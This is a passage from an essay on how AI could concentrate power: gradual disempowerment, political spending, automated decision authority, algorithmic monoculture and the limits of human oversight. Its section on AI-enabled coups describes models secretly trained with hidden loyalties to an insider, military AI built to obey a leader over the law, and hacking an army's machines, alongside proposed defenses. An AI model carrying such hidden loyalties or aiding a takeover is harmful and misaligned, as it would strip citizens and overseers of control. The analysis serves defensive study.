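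In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued. In early rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

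Both sides had a serious argument. Voters elect the government but had no say in who wrote Anthropic's restrictions. If a company can forbid lawful uses of a technology the military depends on, its executives are making defense policy. But sellers routinely set conditions, and customers who object can go elsewhere. Surveillance laws also predate AI that can read everyone's messages, so they may permit things that legislators never considered.

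The department could turn to OpenAI instead, which limited the effect of Anthropic's refusal. If Anthropic had been the only company with a good enough model, its two restrictions would in practice have bound the US military. No company's refusal would have mattered if the government could have forced every supplier to comply. Competition between suppliers therefore protected the government from Anthropic, but it also made a refusal easier to get around.

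Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". It was between two powerful organizations, and the people the military might have watched had no say in it. Their protection depended on a company's contract terms and on judges. OpenAI's safeguards are no easier to assess from outside, since Not For Private Gain was still asking in September whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the company's contract with the department.

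### The leverage argument

Larkfield's claims staff could once have gone on strike and stopped the company from settling claims. After the software replaces them, they have nothing to withhold. They have lost leverage, meaning whatever lets people make a company or government heed them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that whole populations could lose it in the same way, without anyone plotting to take it from them. The argument has three premises:

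1. Institutions heed people partly because they need their labor, taxes and military service.
2. AI can remove that need.
3. Votes and legal rights then lose much of their force.

A hypothetical example shows how automation can weaken a general strike. A government collects $100 billion a year, of which $60 billion depends on people working. A month-long strike costs it $5 billion, so it would save money by granting the strikers a pension increase worth $2 billion. After automation, only $5 billion of its revenue depends on people working. The same strike now costs it about $0.4 billion, so waiting is cheaper than granting the increase. The strikers can still vote the government out, so whether they keep power over it depends on whether their votes remain effective.

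Institutions may heed people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments wanting skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. They also say that public education contributed substantially to the later move to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

Voting rights had other causes too. Swiss women had worked and paid taxes for generations before they won the vote in national elections in 1971, when a majority of men approved it in a referendum. The country's need for their work and taxes had not been enough, and the women also had to change men's minds. Parties have extended the vote because they expected the new voters to support them, and some reformers wanted it extended because they thought it was right.

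Retired people are another awkward case for the premise. They do little paid work and many receive more from the government than they pay in, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. A defender of the leverage argument can reply that retirees are a minority in countries that still depend on workers, and that those workers expect to retire too. That is plausible, but it still means people can keep political influence long after the government stops needing their labor. The premise is only that institutions heed people "partly" because they need them, and the smaller that part is, the less AI threatens people's influence.

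**Can AI remove the need?** The tax side is the easiest to measure. Taxes on company profits provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If most income went to the owners of chips and robots, rich countries would become more like Saudi Arabia, but would depend on AI companies for revenue instead of oil.

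Workers still receive about half of US income, so no government is close to this point. They would keep their bargaining power under partial automation, so the premise holds only if nearly all work, including physical work, is automated.

Government would still depend on whoever paid the taxes. If three AI companies provided 60% of its revenue and could move abroad, their executives would have more leverage than any union ever had. This makes the second premise more worrying for ordinary people, because others would gain the influence they lost.

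Soldiers and police may be a more important check on governments than taxpayers. Protesters have sometimes brought down governments because troops refused to fire on them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this check in two ways, by replacing people who might refuse and by helping governments detect unrest before it spreads. A country could prevent much of this by keeping people in charge of the use of force, even if machines did everything else.

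Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens would find it harder to understand decisions well enough to object. A government that lost little by ignoring its voters would also have less reason to preserve their rights.

Oil states are the closest test, because their governments can pay their bills without taxing many people. In a 2019 paper, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. It is still one of the world's most democratic countries, even though its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per resident.

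Researchers dispute whether oil causes dictatorship. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for growing resource wealth to make them less democratic. Poor, badly governed countries may simply be more likely to rely on oil, because they have little other industry. Michael Ross, who has argued that oil hinders democracy, and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm began around the end of the 1970s, when governments took over oil production and kept far more of the money. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on who receives the income, and averaging over a whole century hides that effect.

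Even dictatorships with similar resource income can differ widely in how much they reduce child deaths. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had slightly more than $8,000 in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler for decades. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which gives some rulers a reason to buy support with public services.

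Rulers who don't need their people's taxes may still treat them well if they fear them. But good treatment doesn't necessarily include political power. Omanis got hospitals but still couldn't replace their ruler. Better surveillance and automated policing could also remove rulers' fear of their people, and with it this reason to treat them well.

The evidence on oil states supports a narrower conclusion than the third premise. Revenue that doesn't depend on citizens is dangerous where democracy is already weak, but strong institutions can survive it. But no oil state has automated its army and civil service, so Norway's success doesn't show what would happen if a state also stopped depending on its citizens as soldiers and officials.

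### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to the whole argument. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it down. They picture a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although technological upheavals have usually provoked organized resistance. People who expect AI to take their jobs may mobilize years before it can.

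Hadshar mentions that AI might make direct democracy more practical by summarizing what millions of people want, and could make government more transparent. A tenants' group with no money for lawyers could use a cheap model to search a 900-page housing bill overnight and find the clause that would raise its members' rent.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but think competition will defeat it. A company that keeps its employees loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that limits military AI risks falling behind its rivals. Both sides could be right at different times. Resistance is most likely to succeed while employers still need workers and governments still need their taxes, which is also when the danger looks most remote. A law passed then could protect people later, if courts and officials kept enforcing it.

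### A dividend the payer can stop

Imagine that machines do all the work and a company sends every adult $100,000 a year, so nobody is poor. The company has paid on time for 20 years, but no law or contract requires it to continue, and its directors can stop anyone's payments for any reason.

A woman who used to earn $50,000 a year as a nurse now receives a $100,000 annual dividend from the company. Her old employer could have dismissed her, but it would have lost a nurse, and another hospital would probably have hired her. If the company stops her dividend, it saves $100,000 and loses nothing, while she has no one else to pay her.

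Suppose she wants to criticize the company in public. The directors have never punished a critic and may not want to, but she has to consider that they could. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, meaning that someone can interfere in a person's life at will, whether or not they ever do. On his view, she is unfree even if the directors are kind. Someone who thinks only actual interference makes a person unfree would say she has lost nothing so far, but they should still worry that a future board might punish critics.

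Small changes to the arrangement make a large difference:

- If the directors can stop the payment only for everyone at once, they can't single her out, and millions of people have a reason to oppose them together.
- If she has a legal right to the money, she can sue, but this helps only if the courts and the officials who enforce their rulings don't depend on the company.
- If she has saved half of it for ten years, she has $500,000 and can afford to be brave for a while.
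- If the recipients elect the directors, the payment is much safer, although a majority could still vote to cut off an unpopular minority.

Pensioners are already in a milder version of this position, as are Alaskans with their oil dividend, because a legislature can cut their payments. But they can vote against the politicians responsible. Recipients of the imaginary dividend have no such control, and raising the payment to $200,000 wouldn't fix that. It might make things worse, because people would have more to lose by objecting.

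### Money and policy today

AI companies and their investors are already spending heavily on US politics. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterm elections. It wants light national regulation instead of separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor stronger AI safeguards.

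These sums are small for the companies. Anthropic's $20 million was less than three hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company of that size could outspend most of its opponents without its shareholders noticing.

Political spending by rival AI companies partly cancels out, which is better for voters than a united industry would be. But the companies agree on some things. An AI developer that favors safety rules may still oppose a heavy tax on AI profits, and no competitor will pay for a campaign for the tax.

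The effect of political money is also hard to measure. Candidates with more money tend to win, but donors prefer to back likely winners. Some of the effect may never be recorded, as when a legislator quietly drops a bill after seeing what happened to a colleague.

The best-known attempt to measure unequal influence is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared public opinion on 1,779 proposed US policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did. A change had an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it, and a 45% chance when four in five did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the average citizen's opinion had almost no effect of its own.

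Critics pointed out that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that when the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a gap too small to suggest an oligarchy. Gilens and Page replied that ordinary people don't have influence if they win only when the affluent happen to agree with them.

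The data can't fully settle this because the two groups nearly always want the same thing, which makes it difficult to see which one the government is following. The study also defines "affluent" as richer than about 90% of Americans, a group that includes successful dentists, so we can learn little from the study about a founder who can fund a national campaign alone.

Automation could drive the interests of the rich and everyone else apart. A dentist and a bus driver both live mainly on their work, and both want low unemployment. If most income came from AI capital, people who owned a lot of it would disagree with everyone else about how heavily to tax it. Senator Sanders's proposed AI fund may be an early example of this conflict, since it had broad support in one survey but has very little in Congress. Legal doubts and weakly held public opinion may explain that gap just as well as the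 influence of money does.

In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that the United States of the 1950s, with its progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy, would probably have contained the damage from AI, but that today's concentration of wealth and influence will magnify it. He adds that AI could provoke a backlash against that concentration. His comparison is speculative, but it fits the evidence from Norway, where good institutions came before the money.

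### A faster route

A small group might use AI to seize a government directly, rather than gain power gradually as its wealth grows and other people lose leverage. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen. Coups normally need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse or warn others. AI systems that did those people's jobs could remove the need for their cooperation.

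A head of state might have military AI built to obey him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might secretly train models to serve his or her own interests, and that loyalty could persist as governments bought the models and used them to build new ones. A group with sole access to the most capable systems could also use them to plan a takeover or hack an army's machines.

Hadshar notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that seizing one government would still leave the plotters far from controlling the world. But a coup may not need a large force. A few battalions have sometimes been enough because they persuaded the rest of the army to stay out. Her proposed defenses include training AI to follow the law, checking models for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the best systems. These have to be in place before an attempt, since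 the plotters would control the AI systems afterwards.

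## How automation moves decision authority to fewer people

People who plan a coup need AI to replace soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Companies and governments already remove employees from decisions for ordinary reasons such as saving money. An agency that replaces 1,000 caseworkers with software may still decide 200,000 cases a year, but far fewer people influence the outcomes.

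### Who settles the outcome

Decision authority is the actual power to determine an outcome for other people. One way to find who or what has it is to imagine changing one part of the process at a time. If a different automated score would have changed the outcome but a different employee would not have, the decision was automated, even if the employee signed it.

A bank might refuse 98 of every 100 loan applicants who score below 600. A loan officer signs each refusal, but another officer would almost always have made the same decision. An applicant refused with a score of 590 would usually have gotten the loan with a score of 610. Authority over her application therefore lies with the people who designed the score and those who chose 600 as the cutoff.

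A caseworker who accepts 97% of the software's recommendations may still be making the decisions herself, if she reads every file, judges it independently and rejects the 3% she thinks are wrong. But if she clicks "accept" unless she notices a typing error, the software determines the outcome. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so her working conditions are better evidence of who has authority. If she gets four minutes per file and has to write a justification only when she disagrees, she probably has little authority.

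When a company gives an AI agent a budget, people and software share authority over the spending. Larkfield might give an agent $50,000 a month to hire plumbers for emergency repairs, with a limit of $2,000 per job. A manager decides how much the agent can spend, and the agent chooses the plumbers. If the agent stops calling a plumber and he loses half his income, the decision that matters to him is automated. If the agent asks for a bigger budget every month and the manager always agrees, the manager no longer has much authority over the budget either.

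### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law uses a narrower test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about individuals that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). One example the GDPR gives is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The regulation allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents.

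The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could hire someone just to click "accept". In 2018 guidance, EU data protection regulators said that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Another possible loophole arises when one company calculates a score and a different company acts on it.

The EU Court of Justice addressed that loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay loans by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly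 how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

If the Court had accepted this argument, OQ could not have gotten an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

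The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court as saying that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court left the German court to decide whether German law authorized the scoring.

This ruling focuses on which company has effective power over a decision, not which one signs it, but it also makes SCHUFA's legal duties depend on how its customers behave. SCHUFA might sell the same score to one bank that almost always follows it and to another that treats it as one factor among ten. Producing the score would be an automated decision only for the first bank's applicants. The GDPR also protects only individuals, so a self-employed plumber could invoke Article 22 against Larkfield's agent, but a plumbing company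 with ten employees could not.

### From the front desk to the design team

Officials' authority began moving to software designers long before modern AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed large public agencies, such as the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. It focuses on discretion, an official's freedom to judge a case within the rules.

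The change is easiest to follow in an invented agency that pays less housing benefit to people who live with a partner:

1. Officials meet the claimants. One woman's boyfriend stays four nights a week, and an official talks to her and decides whether he lives there. A thousand officials each decide about 200 cases a year.
2. Officials fill in a form on a screen. It asks whether the claimant has a partner at home, yes or no, and software calculates the payment. The official still chooses the answer but has nowhere to explain an unusual situation.
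3. Software gets the answer from government databases. Twelve designers have decided that a partner is anyone in a relationship with the claimant who has registered at the same address. No official sees an ordinary case.

The designers now have the discretion that officials used to have. They must turn vague words in the law into exact rules, choose which databases to trust, and set thresholds. If the agency investigates every household with a fraud score above 80, it might investigate 2,000 households, and lowering the threshold to 70 might add 4,000. When a thousand officials made these judgments, the strict and lenient ones partly balanced each other, but now the designers can add those 4,000 households in one meeting.

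Bovens and Zouridis thought computers had nearly perfected the way agencies carried out the law. They also asked who would control the designers' discretion and how people with difficult cases would get fair treatment.

When an agency buys software from a vendor, authority moves outside the agency, and the customer may keep little influence. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the hiring-software company pymetrics. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role being filled from random people in the pymetrics database. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees.

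The chain gets longer if the vendor builds its product on another company's AI model. When that company updates the model, an agency's software may start refusing claims it would have approved last month, even though nobody at the agency or the vendor wanted a stricter policy. The agency is still legally responsible for those refusals.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks their claims later. During the 2010s, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far too much. Some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

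Parliament wrote the benefits law, but the tax authority decided to read it as all-or-nothing. For example, a family with childcare costs of €12,000 might receive €10,000 in benefits and have to pay the other €2,000 themselves. If they could prove that they had paid only €1,700 of their share, a proportional rule would have made them repay about €250, but the authority demanded the whole €10,000. The highest administrative court for benefits cases accepted this reading until October 2019.

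From 2013, a risk model helped choose which families to check by scoring applications and sending those with the highest scores to officials for review. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that the model used applicants' nationality as a risk factor, and that officials got no explanation of why a family had a high score.

These officials could ask for receipts and decide whether the documents were good enough. But if they found a gap, they couldn't limit the repayment to that amount. The size of a family's debt depended far more on how the law was interpreted than on which caseworker handled the file.

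In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, bias in a risk model affected which families the tax authority checked, but the model didn't turn a missing €300 into a €10,000 debt. The authority also investigated groups of families because they used the same childcare agency. In 2017, one of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had treated one such group wrongly and should compensate them, but it did not follow her advice. Senior officials and judges would have had the same power over repayments if human investigators had replaced the risk model.

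### When many institutions use one model

The Dutch parents dealt with a single authority, whereas a job applicant whom one employer misjudges can normally try another. But a second application may not help if both employers use the same software. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes how Kyle Behm's job applications kept failing. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down because of a mental health condition.

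Monoculture can hurt employers too. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers can end up with worse staff when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In a simple example, two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is outstanding. The firms choose one after the other, in random order. Software ranks the outstanding applicant first 50% of the time, and a human reviewer does so 45% of the time. When the outstanding applicant isn't ranked first, second and third place are equally likely.

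If both firms use the software, they work from the same list, and one of them hires her unless she comes last. Her chance of getting a job is 75%. If each firm has its own reviewer, the first firm hires her 45% of the time. When it misses her, the second firm's reviewer takes a fresh look and prefers her to the other remaining applicant about 59% of the time:

Chance that one firm hires her = 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.59 = 0.77

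Each firm still has a reason to use the software, because it improves that firm's chance of hiring her whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, both do slightly worse than if neither had. The problem disappears if the software is accurate enough. At 60% accuracy, sharing it would raise her chance of a job to 80%.

The best field data come from pymetrics, whose software recommends job applicants to employers. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software did not recommend about 42% of them, and employers were unlikely to consider those further. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if each application had a separate 42% chance of failing. Among those who applied for ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation, when chance alone would produce far less than 1%. These benchmarks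 are rough because some jobs are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues still found more people rejected for every job than chance would explain when they used each job's own rejection rate.

Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly because of a headache could be judged on those results in every application that used pymetrics during that time.

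Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejections looked independent of one another. But the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor, because the experimenters made the invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a poorly qualified one may fail everywhere even when every employer has its own reviewer. The pymetrics data contain no separate measure of ability, so they can't show how many rejections were mistakes.

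Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job. If they applied somewhat more widely than they really had, they would need 25 applications for a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

Employers can now use large language models for the same job. Buying from different AI companies may not restore much variety, because most leading models learn partly from the same public text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors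 even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem.

Shared errors are worse when they affect some groups more than others. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that correlated biases in language models produce unequal rates of exclusion from jobs. The experiment with 83,000 applications found that discrimination by human employers differed greatly between companies, so an applicant who met a prejudiced employer had a reasonable chance of finding a fairer one. That is harder if the software at every company has the same bias.

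*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* usefully considers which candidates get jobs rather than which ones an algorithm screens out. Five firms with one vacancy each will hire five people whether or not they share a ranking, so sharing one mostly changes who gets the jobs. The people at the bottom may still do worse over time, since a shared ranking could put them last again at the next five firms. Loans and benefits aren't limited to a fixed number of people. If every bank adopts the same score and cutoff, more people could be unable to borrow from any bank, without anyone else getting a loan in their place.

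### Delegation inside AI companies

AI companies are also handing their own work to software. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. The share had been about 1% early in the year. "Led" comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates how much of each one AI does:

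| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1: Marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | Nearly all of the work |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly direct the work and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely and make the decisions |
| 4: Leads | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
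| 5: Autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Claude therefore did most of the work in that 26%, while people supervised and approved it. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026) reports that none of the work Anthropic measured reached level 5, and that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the rapid rise is more informative than the exact percentage.

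The figure measures work, not who had authority. A researcher who approves Claude's experiments may be like either kind of caseworker. Choosing what to try next is one of the main ways researchers use their judgment. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of these choices at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As Claude gets better at this, researchers have less reason to overrule it.

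The volume of work also limits what people can approve individually. According to Reuters, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screened each action before an agent could carry it out. It screened more than a billion actions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. The system handled more than 370 actions a second, far too many for people to check one by one. The people who design the screening rules therefore have much of the authority over what the agents may do.

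Executives still decide which models to train and when to release them, but they need fewer people to carry out those decisions. A research director who once needed 50 engineers for a project might need five engineers and a few thousand AI agents, which leaves 45 fewer people who could object if the project is dangerous. An agent might also refuse, but the company trains it and can try to change what it refuses.

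Outsiders have trouble checking how far automation has moved decision authority to fewer people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers.

### The case for central decisions

Spreading authority among many people can be unfair. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of US asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%. Those applicants could not choose their judge. A single rule would at least have treated similar people alike, and voters could have debated whether it was too strict.

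Central systems are also fast. If Larkfield's software approves a valid claim in minutes, a family can hire a plumber that afternoon instead of borrowing money for two months. Delays can do more harm than occasional mistakes, especially when a government is sending emergency payments to people who have lost their income.

Software also makes some kinds of inspection much easier. Bommasani and colleagues could test hundreds of pymetrics models on the same 939 applicants because each model always gave the same answer to the same data. If hundreds of recruiters judged the same people, fatigue and memory would affect the results. Engineers who find a mistake in a central rule can also correct it for everyone at once, without retraining a thousand officials.

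These advantages are strongest for simple decisions with clear rules, such as calculating a student grant from a parent's income. They are weaker for language models, whose reasons nobody can read as a list of rules, and for systems whose owners keep outsiders from inspecting them, as SCHUFA did with its weights. A bad rule applied fairly consistently, as the Dutch all-or-nothing rule was, can also do more harm because no lenient official softens it.

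An agency can apply a central rule to ordinary cases and let officials depart from it when the result would be absurd. The Dutch parliament made a similar change to the benefits law in 2020, letting the tax authority reduce unreasonably harsh repayments. Such discretion brings back some of the inconsistency between officials, but it would give a family with a €300 gap in its receipts a chance of keeping its home.

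## When human oversight works and when it fails

Officials who are allowed to depart from a rule can protect people only if they notice when the rule gives a bad result. Many laws and companies rely on human oversight, meaning supervision by people who can understand, correct or stop an automated system. They catch some of the software's errors but also make their own.

### What a reviewer adds

Human review can add more errors than it removes. For example, software might make 10,000 decisions and get 500 of them wrong. A reviewer reads them all and corrects 60% of the errors, which leaves 200. But she also overturns 5% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 475 errors and brings the total to 675. If she overturned only 2% of the correct decisions, she would add 190 errors and the total would be 390.

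For N decisions with E errors, the result depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches (c) and the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns (w):

Errors after review = (1 − c) × E + w × (N − E)

With a catch rate of 60%, she reduces the total only if she wrongly overturns fewer than about 3.2% of the correct decisions.

The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for a reviewer to reduce errors. If the software made only 100 errors, the more careful reviewer, who overturns 2% of correct decisions, would leave 238 errors. She would reduce errors only if she kept that rate below 0.6%.

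The less careful reviewer can do much better by choosing which decisions to read. Suppose 2,000 of the original 10,000 decisions are refusals, and 400 of the 500 errors are among them. If she reads only the refusals, she corrects 240 errors and adds 80, which leaves 340 in total. That is fewer than the careful reviewer leaves after reading all 10,000 decisions, and she reads only a fifth as many.

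These totals count all errors equally. Wrongly refusing an $18,000 claim can ruin a family, while wrongly paying one barely affects a large insurer. A reviewer who replaces 100 wrongful refusals with 120 wrongful payments may still do some good.

### Five conditions

A reviewer needs information, competence, time, authority and an incentive to find mistakes. If Larkfield hires someone to check its refusal of the retired teacher's claim, he needs to see her photographs as well as the software's decision. He also needs to know what a slow leak looks like, have enough time to study the pictures, and be able to order the payment without losing his bonus.

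The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) uses a similar list from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, and describes several cases in which a condition was missing:

| Missing condition | Case |
|---|---|
| Information | Boeing 737 MAX pilots knew too little about software that could push the plane's nose down, which contributed to two fatal crashes |
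| Competence | Judges and police in Spain's Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret risk scores for domestic violence |
| Time | Polish employment advisers had too many cases to check how an algorithm had classified job seekers |
| Authority | An advisory group to the UK exam regulator Ofqual had no power to change the algorithm that set students' grades in 2020 |
| Incentive | Australian welfare staff had targets that rewarded issuing many debt notices, whether or not they were accurate |

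One missing condition can make the others useless. The Australian staff had the power to override the notices and understood them well enough to do so, but management wanted a high volume of notices.

Incentives can also influence people's decisions without explicit targets. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some got recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

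### Before, during and after the decision

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common classification of human oversight. A reviewer "in the loop" approves each decision before it takes effect, while one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. People "over the loop" set objectives and review overall results. A reviewer can also examine decisions afterwards.

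Human approval can prevent harm, but it is slow, and a reviewer who has just read 99 good decisions may barely look at the next one.

Monitoring lets one person cover far more decisions, but people are bad at staying alert for rare failures. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies automate a job because a machine does it better, then ask a person to check the machine. She called this "an impossible task". In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

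Reviewing decisions afterwards costs the least because reviewers can read a sample. A random tenth of the 10,000 decisions would contain about 50 errors, of which the reviewer would catch 30. The other 470 or so errors in the full set would stand unless engineers could use those 30 to find a fault and trace it through the remaining cases. Even then, people may already have gone months without money.

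Larkfield could combine all three. One person might have to approve each refusal above $10,000, while another watches the daily refusal rate and can pause the software if the rate jumps from 8% to 15%. A third could read a random sample each month to find mistakes that are too small or steady to trigger an alarm.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People develop it because following software that is usually right often works better than relying on their own judgment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to be right, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

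*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes a 2023 study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. These figures don't predict error rates in real clinics, because the researchers invented the suggestions and a hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong so often.

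Better software can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality. Those with the better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

Explanations can help a reviewer find an AI system's mistakes, but they can also make those mistakes more convincing. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS cites, wrong recommendations with simple explanations made clinicians worse at choosing antidepressants.

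People don't always copy what a machine tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which physicians' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how often the physicians would have caught a wrong suggestion.

### Experiments on people working with AI

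Early experiments mostly gave people a score or label and asked for a judgment. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had online workers predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Only some saw an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw it still made worse predictions than the algorithm alone, and couldn't tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been. The scores also led them to give higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. Judges might have used the scores differently.

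In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

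*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes an experiment from that analysis that shows how this happens. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI helped people, but they overruled it too often when it was right. In an experiment on identifying birds, by contrast, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were good at the task could also tell when to trust the AI.

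Those experiments mostly used older, specialized AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only the 171 results that include a measurement of AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments.

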